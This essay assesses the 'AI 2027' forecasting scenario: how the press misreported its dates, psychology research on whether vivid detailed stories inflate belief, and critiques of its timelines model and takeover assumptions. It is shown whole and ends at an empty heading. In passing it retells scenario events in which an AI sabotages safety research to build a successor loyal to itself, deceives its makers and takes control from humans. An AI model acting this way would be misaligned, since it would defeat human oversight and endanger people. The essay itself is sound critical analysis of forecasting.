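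The complaint about confidence fits Inc. much better than the Guardian, which reported both the "most likely" hedge and the longer timelines. The Guardian's headline and opening do give a stronger impression than its later paragraphs, but The Independent hedged the date in almost the same way and did not draw this complaint.

The complaint about mixed statistics is sound, and the team accepts part of the blame. It calls the comparison wrong but "tricky", since "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". To compare like with like, a journalist needed either two modes or two medians, but the team had prominently displayed only the old mode and the new median.

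The team also changed the forecasting website, which now opens with Kokotajlo's estimates. It used to open with Lifland's, and an explanation in the top left corner had always identified them as his, but most visitors want the date, and the press associated the project with Kokotajlo. The new default keeps visitors who skip the explanation from mistaking Lifland's estimates for Kokotajlo's.

One reader proposed a more drastic fix, which was to rename the scenario something like "If AI was 2027". The reader argued that many people remember only the title and judge the authors by it, so if the authors' views changed but the title didn't, those people would later think the authors had altered their predictions to fit the evidence. Kokotajlo replied that the team had the same worry, but he disliked the idea because renaming seemed to give up a lot to draw attention to something the team had been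 saying since the beginning. He added that it might have to be done, but he preferred to publish several large scenarios with different dates, including one called "AI 2032" based on Lifland's median.

His objection underrates the problem. The team had been saying it since the beginning, but in notes, posts and interviews that each reached only some of the people who saw the title. A second scenario with a later year in its title would correct the impression only for people who noticed both.

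The error also continued after the correction. *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline*, in the industry publication Capacity, calls 2027 the scenario's "central estimate", a phrase that fits a median, but 2027 was the mode. In October 2026, nine months after the team's post, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 in January, which is wrong on both years. The headline was also badly out of date, because in August Kokotajlo had put even odds on a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029.

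A month later, in November, Lifland and colleagues published an update under a strong headline of their own, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the text, they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and their main forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows the work much. The title omits both the range and the condition. "After all" also suggests that the team had originally predicted 2027, abandoned that prediction and then returned to it, which is the impression the January correction was meant to remove.

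At least one press article handled this forecast more carefully. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo's statement that the intelligence explosion now seems to be coming in 2027. It then explains that even most people who worry about such risks expect the most extreme ones in a few years rather than a few months, and that many of their premises remain hotly contested. It also notes that Anthropic had redacted the most important data in the METR report behind much of the alarm. The article presents these caveats near the top and without statistics.

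### What readers took away

Readers may have understood something different from what journalists wrote. Some will have seen only a headline, while others will have read Kokotajlo's quoted post and realized that his forecast had changed only a little. The AI Futures Project says feedback suggests other people were confused too, but people who send feedback are unlikely to be typical.

The articles are also a poor sample. The team listed some of them because they contained mistakes, so the articles can't be used to estimate what share of the coverage was wrong. Several of the others retell the Guardian's report, and five articles that repeat one comparison are weaker evidence than five journalists making the same mistake independently.

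Many people encounter *AI 2027* outside its website. The AI Futures Project recommended a YouTube video about the scenario as fairly accessible when a reader asked for simpler explanations. A viewer who never visits the website won't see its boxes or notes, so the video's makers decide which doubts that viewer hears.

Measuring what people took away would require a survey. It could ask what chance Kokotajlo gave, when *AI 2027* appeared, to AGI arriving by the end of 2027. The right answer is below 50%, because his median was 2028. If most people who had read the website answered 80% or 90%, the caveats would have failed even with readers who had access to all of them. If website readers answered correctly and newspaper readers did not, the caveats would have been lost in the press coverage.

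The researchers would have to assign people at random to the website, an article or a video. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether the notes had made readers more careful or whether careful people had chosen to open the notes. They should also ask what readers themselves believe about AGI, since someone can report the authors' doubts correctly and still be convinced by the story.

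## Does a detailed story raise belief despite its caveats?

A reader may notice every caveat in a scenario and still finish it more convinced than the evidence warrants. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called *AI 2027* a work of fiction made to look like science. He argued that its force comes mostly from narrative technique and little from forecasting.

With help from the novelist Ewan Morrison, Marcus identifies some of the scenario's rhetorical devices. It opens with credentials and a graph. Its descriptions of the AIs start out neutral and become more emotional and humanlike. When a reader might ask how a new system works, the plot moves to Washington. There, the President and his advisers see an early Agent-3 at a briefing and agree that AGI is probably imminent. Their taking the machine seriously makes it easier to believe in. Marcus goes too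 far when he says the scenario gives no means of building such systems, since expandable boxes on the website describe some. But a reader who doesn't open the boxes sees roughly the story he describes.

Marcus's best evidence is a graph in the timelines supplement, which shows three forecasts of when AI will match the best human programmers. Only one gives even a 50% chance of this by 2027, and all three allow for much later dates, even beyond 2050. Marcus complains that the thriller conveys none of this.

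Marcus also calculates a probability for the story. He supposes that it needs eight unlikely developments, gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous, and assumes for simplicity that they are independent. The chance of all eight is then 0.05^8, or about one in 26 billion. This number is so small almost entirely because he assumes independence. If the eight developments all happened or failed together, the chance would be 5%. The 5% also looks low for the early steps if a short delay is allowed, because the story's authors estimate that real progress in 2025 ran at 65–75% of its pace. The calculation also covers only this exact future, and Marcus says he can't promise that AGI won't arrive within ten years.

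His remark about readers is more useful than his arithmetic. The scenario reminds him of an experiment about a woman named Linda, in which people judged a detailed description more probable than a simpler one that had to be at least as likely. A participant in an online discussion of the scenario's title raised a milder form of this worry, that so much detail might make the story more compelling without adding enough information.

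### The authors' reply

Kokotajlo and his co-authors never claimed that the exact sequence was likely, and their foreword presents it as one of many possible futures.

They also say that concrete claims expose mistakes that vague ones hide, and Marcus's essay is a good example. Because the story gives a date by which AI would be "great" at helping with AI research, he could object that no AI would be that good by the end of 2025.

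Both replies are fair, but they address what the authors claimed and how others can check it. Most people read a story once and check nothing. Lifland considers it an advantage that a story feels more real to readers than an argument, and his critics object to the same effect. Both sides seem to agree that the story influences what readers believe, but disagree about whether it influences them too much.

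### Professional forecasters and the invasion of Poland

Tversky and Kahneman, the psychologists who devised the Linda problem, tested scenarios directly in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Their 115 participants, recruited at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

One group of forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some point in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would completely suspend relations that year. The second scenario can't be more probable than the first, by the conjunction rule, but the second group's average estimate was more than three times as high.

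The same forecasters also judged a question about oil, and 245 Canadian students judged one about a flood. The averages are geometric means, which reduce the effect of a few very high answers.

| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US–Soviet relations suspended: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and suspension: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
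| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes such a flood: 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to ask how likely the suspension would be if the Soviet Union invaded. Their answer is fairly high, which raises their estimate that both events will happen. Tversky and Kahneman think the effect was smaller for oil because a fall in consumption brings high prices to mind even when nobody mentions them. If so, a story raises belief most when it supplies a cause that readers would not have thought of themselves. Many readers of *AI 2027* had probably never considered that an AI might sabotage safety research to build a successor loyal to itself.

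Each forecaster saw only one version, so, as the LessWrong essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". The essay applies the lesson to futurists, whose predictions become less probable with each added detail but may seem more plausible.

However, the use of separate groups also limits what the experiment proves, because no individual forecaster broke a rule of probability. The two groups' averages are inconsistent, and either could be wrong. If the chance of an invasion followed by a suspension really was 0.47%, the forecasters who considered the suspension alone guessed much too low, perhaps because few of them had thought of Poland. In that case, the longer version gave its readers useful information.

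### Why a cause makes a story convincing

In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., chosen at random from a health survey. This time they showed each student both statements and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. 58% wrongly chose the longer statement. When it gave the age of an unrelated Mr G. instead, only 29% did. That version was just as detailed, but the age no longer helped to explain the heart attack.

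Adding a motive can similarly make an event seem more likely. The researchers described a meek importer with a conviction for smuggling who was under police investigation, and asked students to rank four possible findings by probability. Half the students saw "Mr. P. killed one of his employees" on the list. The other half saw the same item with the added detail that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. The motive rules out every other reason for the killing, so it can only lower the probability. But 50% of the students who read the motive ranked the killing above the possibility that he was a drug addict, compared with 23% of those who did not.

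An AI scenario consists largely of causes and motives. Agent-4 sabotages safety work because it wants a successor that shares its goals, and the committee votes to continue because China is close behind. These links make the story useful for thinking because a reader can examine each one, but they are also the kind of detail that made the murder seem more likely.

Tversky and Kahneman found far fewer errors when the parts of a statement were hard to reconcile, as with a man who is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby. A reader who thinks today's AI is unreliable may find a story about AI running a laboratory just as incongruous, and the detail may give that reader more reasons to disbelieve it. This could be why Marcus gave the same vivid story odds of one in 26 billion.

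### What later experiments found

Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, tested the effect again with 1,032 people recruited online. They registered their plan in advance and, as in the Istanbul experiment, showed each version to a separate group. Everyone read about Linda, who is outspoken and was concerned with social justice as a student, and estimated how many of 100 people like her fit a description. The average was about 10 for bank tellers and 19 for bank tellers who are also feminists. More explicit wording did not remove the difference, so misunderstanding the word "and" probably doesn't explain it.

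The same people read about James, who grew up in a bohemian family, dropped out of college and went to Asia to learn crafts. They guessed that 18 out of 100 people like him were Republicans and that 15 were both Republicans and artists. The added detail did not raise the estimate, although it had in some earlier experiments with the same description. Chandrashekar and colleagues call this a likely failure to replicate and point to other research suggesting that the effect depends on context.

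*Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) reports three further preregistered studies in which adults still made conjunction errors, both when judging people's characteristics and in games with poker chips where they could calculate the odds. Adults who made more errors in one kind of task tended to make more in the other.

The general finding is therefore well supported, but it doesn't mean that adding detail always makes a story more convincing. These later experiments support the Istanbul result only indirectly, because they used sketches of people and games of chance rather than forecasts of world events.

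### Imagining an event

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked people to imagine an event instead of showing them a longer description. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

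Some students also had to explain how the event could come about, but this made no further difference. Carroll concluded that an event seems more likely once people can picture it easily, whether or not they have worked out its causes. If this holds for AI scenarios, a dramatic scene could raise belief about as much as the research behind it. However, the students who imagined Carter winning and those who imagined Ford winning may both have changed their views, and comparing the two groups doesn't show how much either one changed.

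Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter extended this work to people's own lives in 1982. People asked to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to think that event was more likely to happen to them. The exercise also influenced their later behaviour.

In two experiments with written murder cases, *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* found that mock jurors gave more weight to a defendant's claim that a DNA match was coincidental when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. Imagination made these jurors doubt an accusation, so the effect is not limited to frightening outcomes, and a vivid account of AI progress stalling might also make that future seem more likely.

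A detailed story may raise belief less when it is about AI. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) note that people's belief that an imagined event could happen to them depends on how well it fits what they know about their own lives, as well as on how clear, familiar and easy to form the image is. Nobody has memories of superintelligence to compare a story with. This could make readers more cautious, or it could leave them with little to judge by except the quality of the story.

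### The many ways Canada could break up

In one exercise from *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his long study of political forecasting, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts about the possible break-up of Canada, at around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec. As Jason Collins recounts in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts first answered the basic question, and their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. They then considered many more specific futures, with different combinations of election results, referendum results, economic trouble and ill feeling. The probabilities they gave these futures added up to 158% on average.

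Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ones. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but they did worse here, with totals averaging 209%.

Forecasters often deal with this problem by scaling the numbers down until they add up to 100%, but that does not restore the original judgement. In an invented example, an expert first gives Canada a 20% chance of breaking up and an 80% chance of staying together. After thinking through several kinds of break-up, the expert gives them probabilities that add up to 80%, while the probabilities for staying together still add up to 80%. The total is 160%, and dividing everything by 1.6 leaves each outcome at 50%. The chance of a break-up has risen from 20% to 50% without any new evidence. Collins reports that in the real exercise the foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs'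 level even after the foxes had adjusted their totals.

*Mind Wide Open*, another account of the book, reports that the exercise led people to raise their probabilities for events that never happened. Foxes who specialised in the subject were the most susceptible. Hedgehogs were less susceptible because they tended to scoff at odd possibilities. The account quotes Tetlock as saying that vivid images and plausible plots make it "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

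Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found similar resistance among professional observers of world politics. Those strongly committed to a theory were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly taken a different course. This resistance helps when a story is wrong, but it also protects mistaken theories.

*AI 2027* describes a path to AI takeover in great detail but gives slower futures only a few words in its foreword. Slower futures are harder to write as a plot because delays can have many causes. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios favour an outcome reached through a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Marcus gives examples from the history of AI, including a 2012 promise that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017. No single event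 broke that promise, so a story about it would have no obvious climax.

In Tetlock's experiment on Canada's future, experts had to assign a probability to every possibility, which gave them many chances to set one too high. Most people reading a scenario never write down a probability, and their belief may change less, or change without their noticing.

### What a warning can do

The instructions reminded the students who ranked the findings about Mr P. that other possibilities existed, much as the foreword to *AI 2027* mentions other possible futures. The motive still made the murder seem more likely, so the reminder was not enough to remove the effect. The experiment doesn't show whether the reminder helped at all, because both groups received it.

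Explaining why a longer sequence of events can't be more probable than a shorter one it contains works better in some settings than in others. Tversky and Kahneman asked 88 Stanford students to choose between two sequences of dice rolls, one of which contained the other, and gave them an argument for each. The correct argument was that the shorter sequence must occur whenever the longer one does, and 76% of the students chose it. A similar argument was much less effective in the Linda problem. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the difference to the setting, because a bet on dice encourages people to think about exactly which results would pay. *AI 2027* has a few graphs and forecasts that a reader could think about in the same way, but most of it, like the Linda problem, is about characters with aims and worries.

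In an experiment with 76 adults, Marshall and Meins found that people who thought aloud made fewer errors when judging descriptions of people, though not in games with poker chips. This suggests that a caveat will work better if it makes readers stop and reason.

Labelling a story as fiction seems to do little to limit its effect on readers' beliefs. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock reported in 2000 that readers who were more absorbed in a story held beliefs more consistent with it, and that labelling the story as fact or fiction generally affected neither their absorption nor their beliefs. A label like Branwen's "fictional short story" may therefore not keep readers from drawing conclusions about the real world. But readers can reasonably learn from fiction, and knowing that events are invented gives them no reason to think such events improbable. Clymer gives them a reason by warning that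 he considers his own story improbable, so the result for fiction labels may not apply to his warning.

Authors may hesitate to state their doubts because they fear losing readers' trust. In five experiments published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues told people how uncertain various facts and figures were. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words. Most of the caveats in *AI 2027* are in words, such as "somewhat longer" and "quite plausible". If the finding carries over to forecasts, *AI 2027* could have included its team's medians and probabilities without losing much of its readers' trust.

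A caveat can make readers trust an author more while making them believe the story less. A reader who learns that Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030 should think the 2027 plot less likely. The same reader may also conclude that people who admit such things are honest and careful, and so trust everything else they wrote more. That would often be sensible, since candour is some evidence of reliability. Authors therefore can't assume that each added caveat makes their story less persuasive overall.

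### From one sentence to a long scenario

None of these experiments used an AI scenario, and most of the descriptions were no longer than a paragraph. A longer text could have a larger effect, because it contains more causes and gives readers more time to picture events. It could also have a smaller effect, because it gives readers more details to doubt. For example, someone who accepts the brief claim that "AI escapes human control" might object to a story's account of how a committee of ten would vote.

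The starting probabilities differ as well. The Istanbul forecasters considered both versions very unlikely, and the added invasion raised the average by about a third of a percentage point. The experiment doesn't show how much a scenario would move readers who already give AI takeover a 10% chance. It might also add a third of a percentage point, which nobody would notice, or it might multiply the odds by the same factor as in Istanbul, which would raise their estimate to 27%.

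The direction of the effect and the conditions for it seem likely to transfer to AI scenarios. A story should raise belief most when it supplies a plausible cause that explains the outcome and that the reader had not thought of. Expertise doesn't guarantee protection, since professional forecasters and Tetlock's specialists were susceptible.

A researcher could repeat the Istanbul experiment with questions about AI. One group would estimate the chance that AI takes lasting control from humans by 2035. Another would estimate the chance that spies steal an AI company's best model, that the resulting race leads the company to keep using a suspicious system, and that this system takes lasting control by 2035. A higher average in the second group would show the same inconsistency as in Istanbul. Having half of each group read the foreword's caveats first would test whether the caveats reduce that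 inconsistency.

This would still not show how reading the whole scenario affects someone's beliefs. To test that, one group could read *AI 2027* while another reads a plain list of the same evidence and arguments. Any difference between the groups' estimates of how likely a takeover is would then come from how the material was presented.

### When the reader's first guess was too low

A rise in belief is a mistake only if it takes the reader further from what the evidence supports. Suppose a careful review of the evidence supports a 10% chance of AI takeover. A reader who has never thought about it might begin at 0.1% and finish the story at 5%. Another might begin at 10%, having followed the subject for years, and finish at 30%. The first reader is now closer to 10% and the second is further away, although both read the same words and both found them convincing. (These numbers are invented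 too.)

The best defence of vivid scenarios is that people neglect dangers they can't picture, and an argument about training methods may not help them picture one. Even Marcus mostly welcomes the aim of *AI 2027*, because he thinks too many people are passive about AI and need shaking up. Tversky and Kahneman also accept that scenarios can usefully stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to judge its probability.

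However, the defence applies only to readers who had overlooked the possibility, and many readers of *AI 2027* had not. People who work on AI safety have read about takeover for years, so another story will probably teach them less about whether it is possible, though the scenes may be just as vivid to them. The defence also works better for the broad claim than for the details. A newcomer who had never considered that an AI might deceive its makers learns something important, but has no comparable reason to become more confident that it will happen in September 2027.

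Greater belief in a scenario can also have effects the authors don't want, even if the belief is justified. Marcus argues that stories about imminent AGI help AI companies raise money, and that a plot about rivalry between the United States and China strengthens hawks in both countries. If he is right, the scenario could speed up the race its authors hope to slow down. That is a reason for the authors to consider who will read their story and what those readers will do, but it isn't evidence that AGI is further away.

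One way to test whether vividness corrects neglect or just makes any future seem likely is to see how readers respond to an equally gripping story with the opposite outcome. In that story, AI agents might fail at long tasks, investors lose patience and the leading company close its largest datacentre in 2028. If the same people became more confident of takeover or of stagnation depending on which story they had read last, the storytelling would account for much of the change in their beliefs.

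## Were the authors themselves too confident?

A scenario's authors can be overconfident even when its readers are not, and vice versa. The evidence about the authors is the probabilities they gave, the reasoning behind them, and what has happened since.

In 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published the most detailed criticism of the reasoning behind *AI 2027*. It covers only the timelines supplement, which supports the scenario's date of March 2027 for a superhuman coder. Titotal read the code as well as the text, and objected more to the model's structure than to its numbers.

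### A curve that reaches infinity

The simpler of the supplement's two methods uses METR's measurements of "time horizon". An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of the test tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the main forecasters, started from a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and estimated when it would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic set that threshold at a month and a half, while Lifland chose ten years to allow for the limits of METR's tests.

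If the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, it grows exponentially. Each forecaster gave this curve a probability of roughly 40%, and gave about the same to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling then takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1 and the third about 3.6. The time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

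The total time for n doublings never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes. The curve therefore passes any threshold, even one of a trillion years, before the end of 2029. For later dates the formula gives meaningless answers.

That alone doesn't refute the model, because the simulation stops using the curve once it reaches the threshold, as titotal accepted. A more serious problem is that the curve depends very little on what AI can do now. The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach Lifland's ten years, counted here as 20,000 working hours, from the real starting point and from an absurd one. These times leave out any help AI gives to AI research.

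| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 years 1 month | 3 years 1 month |
| 15 nanoseconds | 19 years 6 months | 3 years 9 months |

Assuming today's AI is 60 billion times worse delays the superexponential result by only eight months. A Reddit user tried the nanosecond start in the full simulation, which mixes several curves. The median moved to 2035, but the mode, or most likely date, stayed in mid-2026. This matters because *AI 2027* takes its dates from something close to the authors' mode.

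The two curves are also hard to tell apart at first. After one year, the superexponential horizon is only about 20% longer than the exponential one. After three years, the exponential horizon is about 64 hours, while the superexponential one is about five working years. A forecaster therefore has to choose between them mostly on theoretical grounds, which titotal found weak.

Lifland and Jurkovic argued that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one hour to one week. Titotal doubted that this holds for language models, which learn from examples, because far more examples exist of short tasks. The forecasters also pointed out that horizons had recently grown faster, but many curves would fit a recent acceleration. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's data, and both matched it about equally well.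 By 2030, one gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

The original simulations varied many inputs but held the 10% and the 15 minutes fixed. The wide spread of dates in the supplement therefore reflected uncertainty about those inputs and about which type of curve applied, but not about the particular superexponential curve. Even the "exponential" option accelerated, because the model separately assumed that AI would speed up AI research.

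### Fitted curves and a misleading graph

The forecasters preferred their other method, which first estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems in machine learning, and then adds time for the skills it doesn't test. In the supplement, a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores puts the date of that match between early 2026 and early 2027 with 80% confidence. But the simulation doesn't use that result. Instead, Lifland entered his own range, from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic entered August 2025 to November 2026.

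Titotal at first called the description a falsehood, but withdrew the word after finding the forecasters' ranges in a table. Titotal still thought most readers would assume that the model used the fitted curve. A forecaster may have good reasons to override a fitted curve, but a reader who sees one will probably take the final range for a measurement, when much of it is personal judgement.

Titotal also complained about a graph in *AI 2027* that shows time horizons bending steeply upwards towards a superhuman coder. Alexander and Kokotajlo shared versions of it and compared new AI models with its curve. The forecasting model hadn't produced that curve, and Lifland confirmed that the graph was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. The caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%, and the original version gave the newest AI a horizon of 30 minutes instead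 of 15. Lifland then ran the simulation, kept only the runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and agreed that the graph didn't represent them well.

The error affected how people later judged the scenario. By early 2026, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo, METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that matches the story, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph. Progress was therefore either about on schedule or about a third slower than predicted, depending on which curve it is compared with.

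### The authors' reply

Lifland replied for Kokotajlo and himself, and the project paid titotal $500 under its bounty scheme. Lifland apologised for the graph and dropped one of the arguments for superexponential growth, which titotal had shown to support the opposite conclusion, if anything. He also agreed to explain that the "exponential" option accelerates and that the forecasters had used their judgement to adjust the RE-Bench dates. By then, the website already had a revised model in which the 10% varied between runs.

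Lifland rejected titotal's main conclusion. Titotal wanted each part of a model to have strong theoretical support or fit the data well. Lifland replied that nobody has good data on some of the most important factors, and that he would rather estimate them than leave them out. He still considered the model the least bad one available. The revised version gave a superhuman coder a 25–40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. He added that even someone very confident that growth had no built-in acceleration should get more than 10% from the rest of the model.

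Both sides have a point. A forecaster who omits a factor for lack of data has assumed that its effect is zero, so a simpler model is not necessarily a more modest one. But Lifland's percentages come from the disputed model, so they can't show that its structure is right. He initially wrote that the critique would not move the team's median much, and later corrected this to say that it plausibly would.

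Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's December 2028, because he allowed extra time for things the model might have missed. In August 2026 he said he was glad he had added the time, and that 2030 now looked closer to the truth. The adjustment suggests he knew the model could be overconfident, but the supplement included it in an "all things considered" forecast with little explanation, so readers couldn't tell how much he distrusted his own model.

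In the discussion that followed, Lifland conceded that the supplement had no prominent statement of how far it relied on judgement, an omission he had always found frustrating in other people's forecasts. One reason he hesitated to add a disclaimer was that readers outside his own circle might then dismiss the forecast as useless, when he thought it quite informative. He added that this might be motivated reasoning. His worry about readers' reactions is understandable, but it influenced how much doubt they got to see.

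Another participant defended the supplement by saying that the authors already had broad reasons to expect powerful AI soon, and built the model to check whether a 2027 date would contradict known trends. That is probably how most people form views on such a question. It also means that the model adds less independent support than its length suggests, although Lifland says it was a significant reason Kokotajlo moved his estimate to 2028.

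A structural error in a forecasting model can make its dates too late rather than too early. A reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading post quoted Alexander's review of an older model by Ajeya Cotra. Her estimates of spending and the price of computing power were close, but she assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%, so her dates were too late. She had said beforehand that she was least sure of this number. Readers therefore knew which part of the model to check, and they couldn't have learned that from a wide range of dates.

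### The shocks that a plan leaves out

Max Harms expects roughly the same future as the authors but criticised their method. In his review for MIRI, he argued that writers who repeatedly imagine the most plausible next step fall into the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. This method leaves out surprises such as tariffs on chips, wars, terrorist attacks and chief executives who turn out to be criminals. Some surprises would speed AI up, but Harms thinks they can't speed it up by as much as others could slow it down.

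His argument is about the size of the shocks, which affects the average date more than the median. Suppose a milestone is 24 months away if nothing unusual happens, with a 10% chance of a breakthrough that saves 12 months and a 10% chance of a war that adds 60. The average wait rises to almost 29 months, but the median is still 24. For the median to move later, delays must also be more likely than accelerations, or several delays must be able to add up. Both seem reasonable for a project that depends on chip factories in Taiwan and on governments continuing to tolerate it.

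Harms says the authors know that their story is unrealistically smooth, which is why it has humans losing control at the end of 2027 when the median is probably around 2030 or 2031. His own most likely date for losing control is in 2028. He predicts that people will look back on the story and find it too fast, because some unlikely event that it left out will have happened. *AI 2027* makes the same prediction in its first note, but Harms wishes it were more visible.

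In August 2026 the team admitted to a related confusion. Its supplementary material had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, such as government intervention, but the forecasters had hardly thought about them, and some had explicitly assumed that there would be none. Readers therefore couldn't know whether a published median included one of the most important kinds of delay. Since the announcement, all the team's forecasts have been for a world in which AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This condition is clear, but anyone who wants to know when AI will actually arrive has to add the delay from any deliberate slowdown.

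### Defences that stand still

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, observed that most critics had disputed the scenario's dates. He also expects AI to arrive later than 2027, but he objects mainly to how the race ending treats defence. The leading AI acquires enormous powers in a few years while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes, even though medicine in the same story has cured cancer and ageing by 2029.

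Buterin considers the attack in which the AI releases biological weapons that spread quietly and then kills almost everyone at once. He estimates that better air filtering could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, telling people within hours that they are infected by a factor of 3, and modestly boosting the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. Sensors that detect unknown viruses would make it hard to infect the world unnoticed. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with filters and lamps.

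He makes similar arguments about computer security and persuasion. Software developers could use powerful AI to find the flaws in their programs before releasing them. People could use their own AI to check what a more powerful one tells them. Such defences wouldn't have to succeed completely, because an AI that already holds a strong position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

Buterin's strongest point is that the scenario is inconsistent, because a story can't have technology transform everything except what would get in the way of its plot. But his defences need someone independent to run them, as he acknowledges. They work only if the leading AI doesn't control all the local security forces, can't hack them all, and can't persuade people that they need no protection. In the race ending, the American and Chinese AIs have already merged their interests and the governments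 rely on their advice, so nobody is left to run the defences against the AIs' wishes. Lifland claims that the outcome is overdetermined once everyone defers to misaligned AIs, as they do here, so the main disagreement is over whether the world would reach that point.

Events so far give Buterin some support. *AI 2027* has OpenBrain's competitors trailing by three to nine months, but Lifland and Kokotajlo judged in February 2026 that the leading American company was at most two months ahead. Several companies of similar strength could supply the independent AIs that his defences require. However, a short lead may still matter if AI greatly speeds up research. At the story's peak, AI makes progress in algorithms about 50 times faster, so two months of work achieves as much as eight years at the ordinary pace.

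Buterin calls his own arguments speculative and says that nobody should act as if they, or the details of *AI 2027*, were nearly certain.

### Which assumptions the caveats covered

The authors hedged their dates repeatedly, though some of the hedges were easy to miss. They also expressed doubt about several parts of the mechanism, including what Agent-4 wants and whether anyone would catch it. They gave less attention to the assumptions that these three critics attacked. In the timelines supplement, the forecasters split their probability between families of growth curves, which showed that they were unsure about the shape of growth, but only to readers who got that far. The note about the mode implies, but does not state, that the scenario assumes no shocks. In the notes to the endings, the authors expressed doubt only about speed, not about whether defenders would keep up.

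Forecasts commonly leave out uncertainty about the model itself. A forecaster can easily change a model's inputs and report the resulting range of dates, but that range doesn't include the ways the model could be wrong, which are harder to list. A reader who accepted the main caveat in *AI 2027* and moved the whole scenario to 2035 would still be assuming that one AI pulls ahead of a world that can't defend itself.

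The omission matters because these critics attack the story's main points, not its details, and Lifland told AXRP that the main points were what the team tried to get right.

### How the 2021 scenario turned out

Much of the authors' reputation rests on Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right", but then admitted several exceptions. An outside evaluation, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), found 35 predictions in the chapters for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 entirely correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct and 7 wrong.

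| Year | Predictions | Entirely correct | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 78% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 44% |

The evaluator was impressed, particularly by how well a 2021 text predicted AI's training costs and revenue. Every failed prediction was at least somewhat speculative. The technical predictions seemed to hold up better than those about society, and the story if anything underestimated what AI could do. The evaluation took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, though Lifland partly checked it. Some predictions, such as "The hype is building", are also hard to get wrong.

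The share of correct predictions fell each year, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on the previous year's. *AI 2027* uses the same method, and its most dramatic events come in its third year and later. Accurate predictions for the first year or two would therefore be weak evidence that its ending is right.

Kokotajlo told Asterisk that reality had stayed closer to the story than he expected and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He accepted that he had overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories. He also thought he was probably wrong about AI propaganda, but he wasn't sure, because the effect might be negligible or might be exactly as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing. This shows that an author who wants his prediction tested can't be proven wrong unless he specifies what to measure.

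### How fast 2025 and 2026 went

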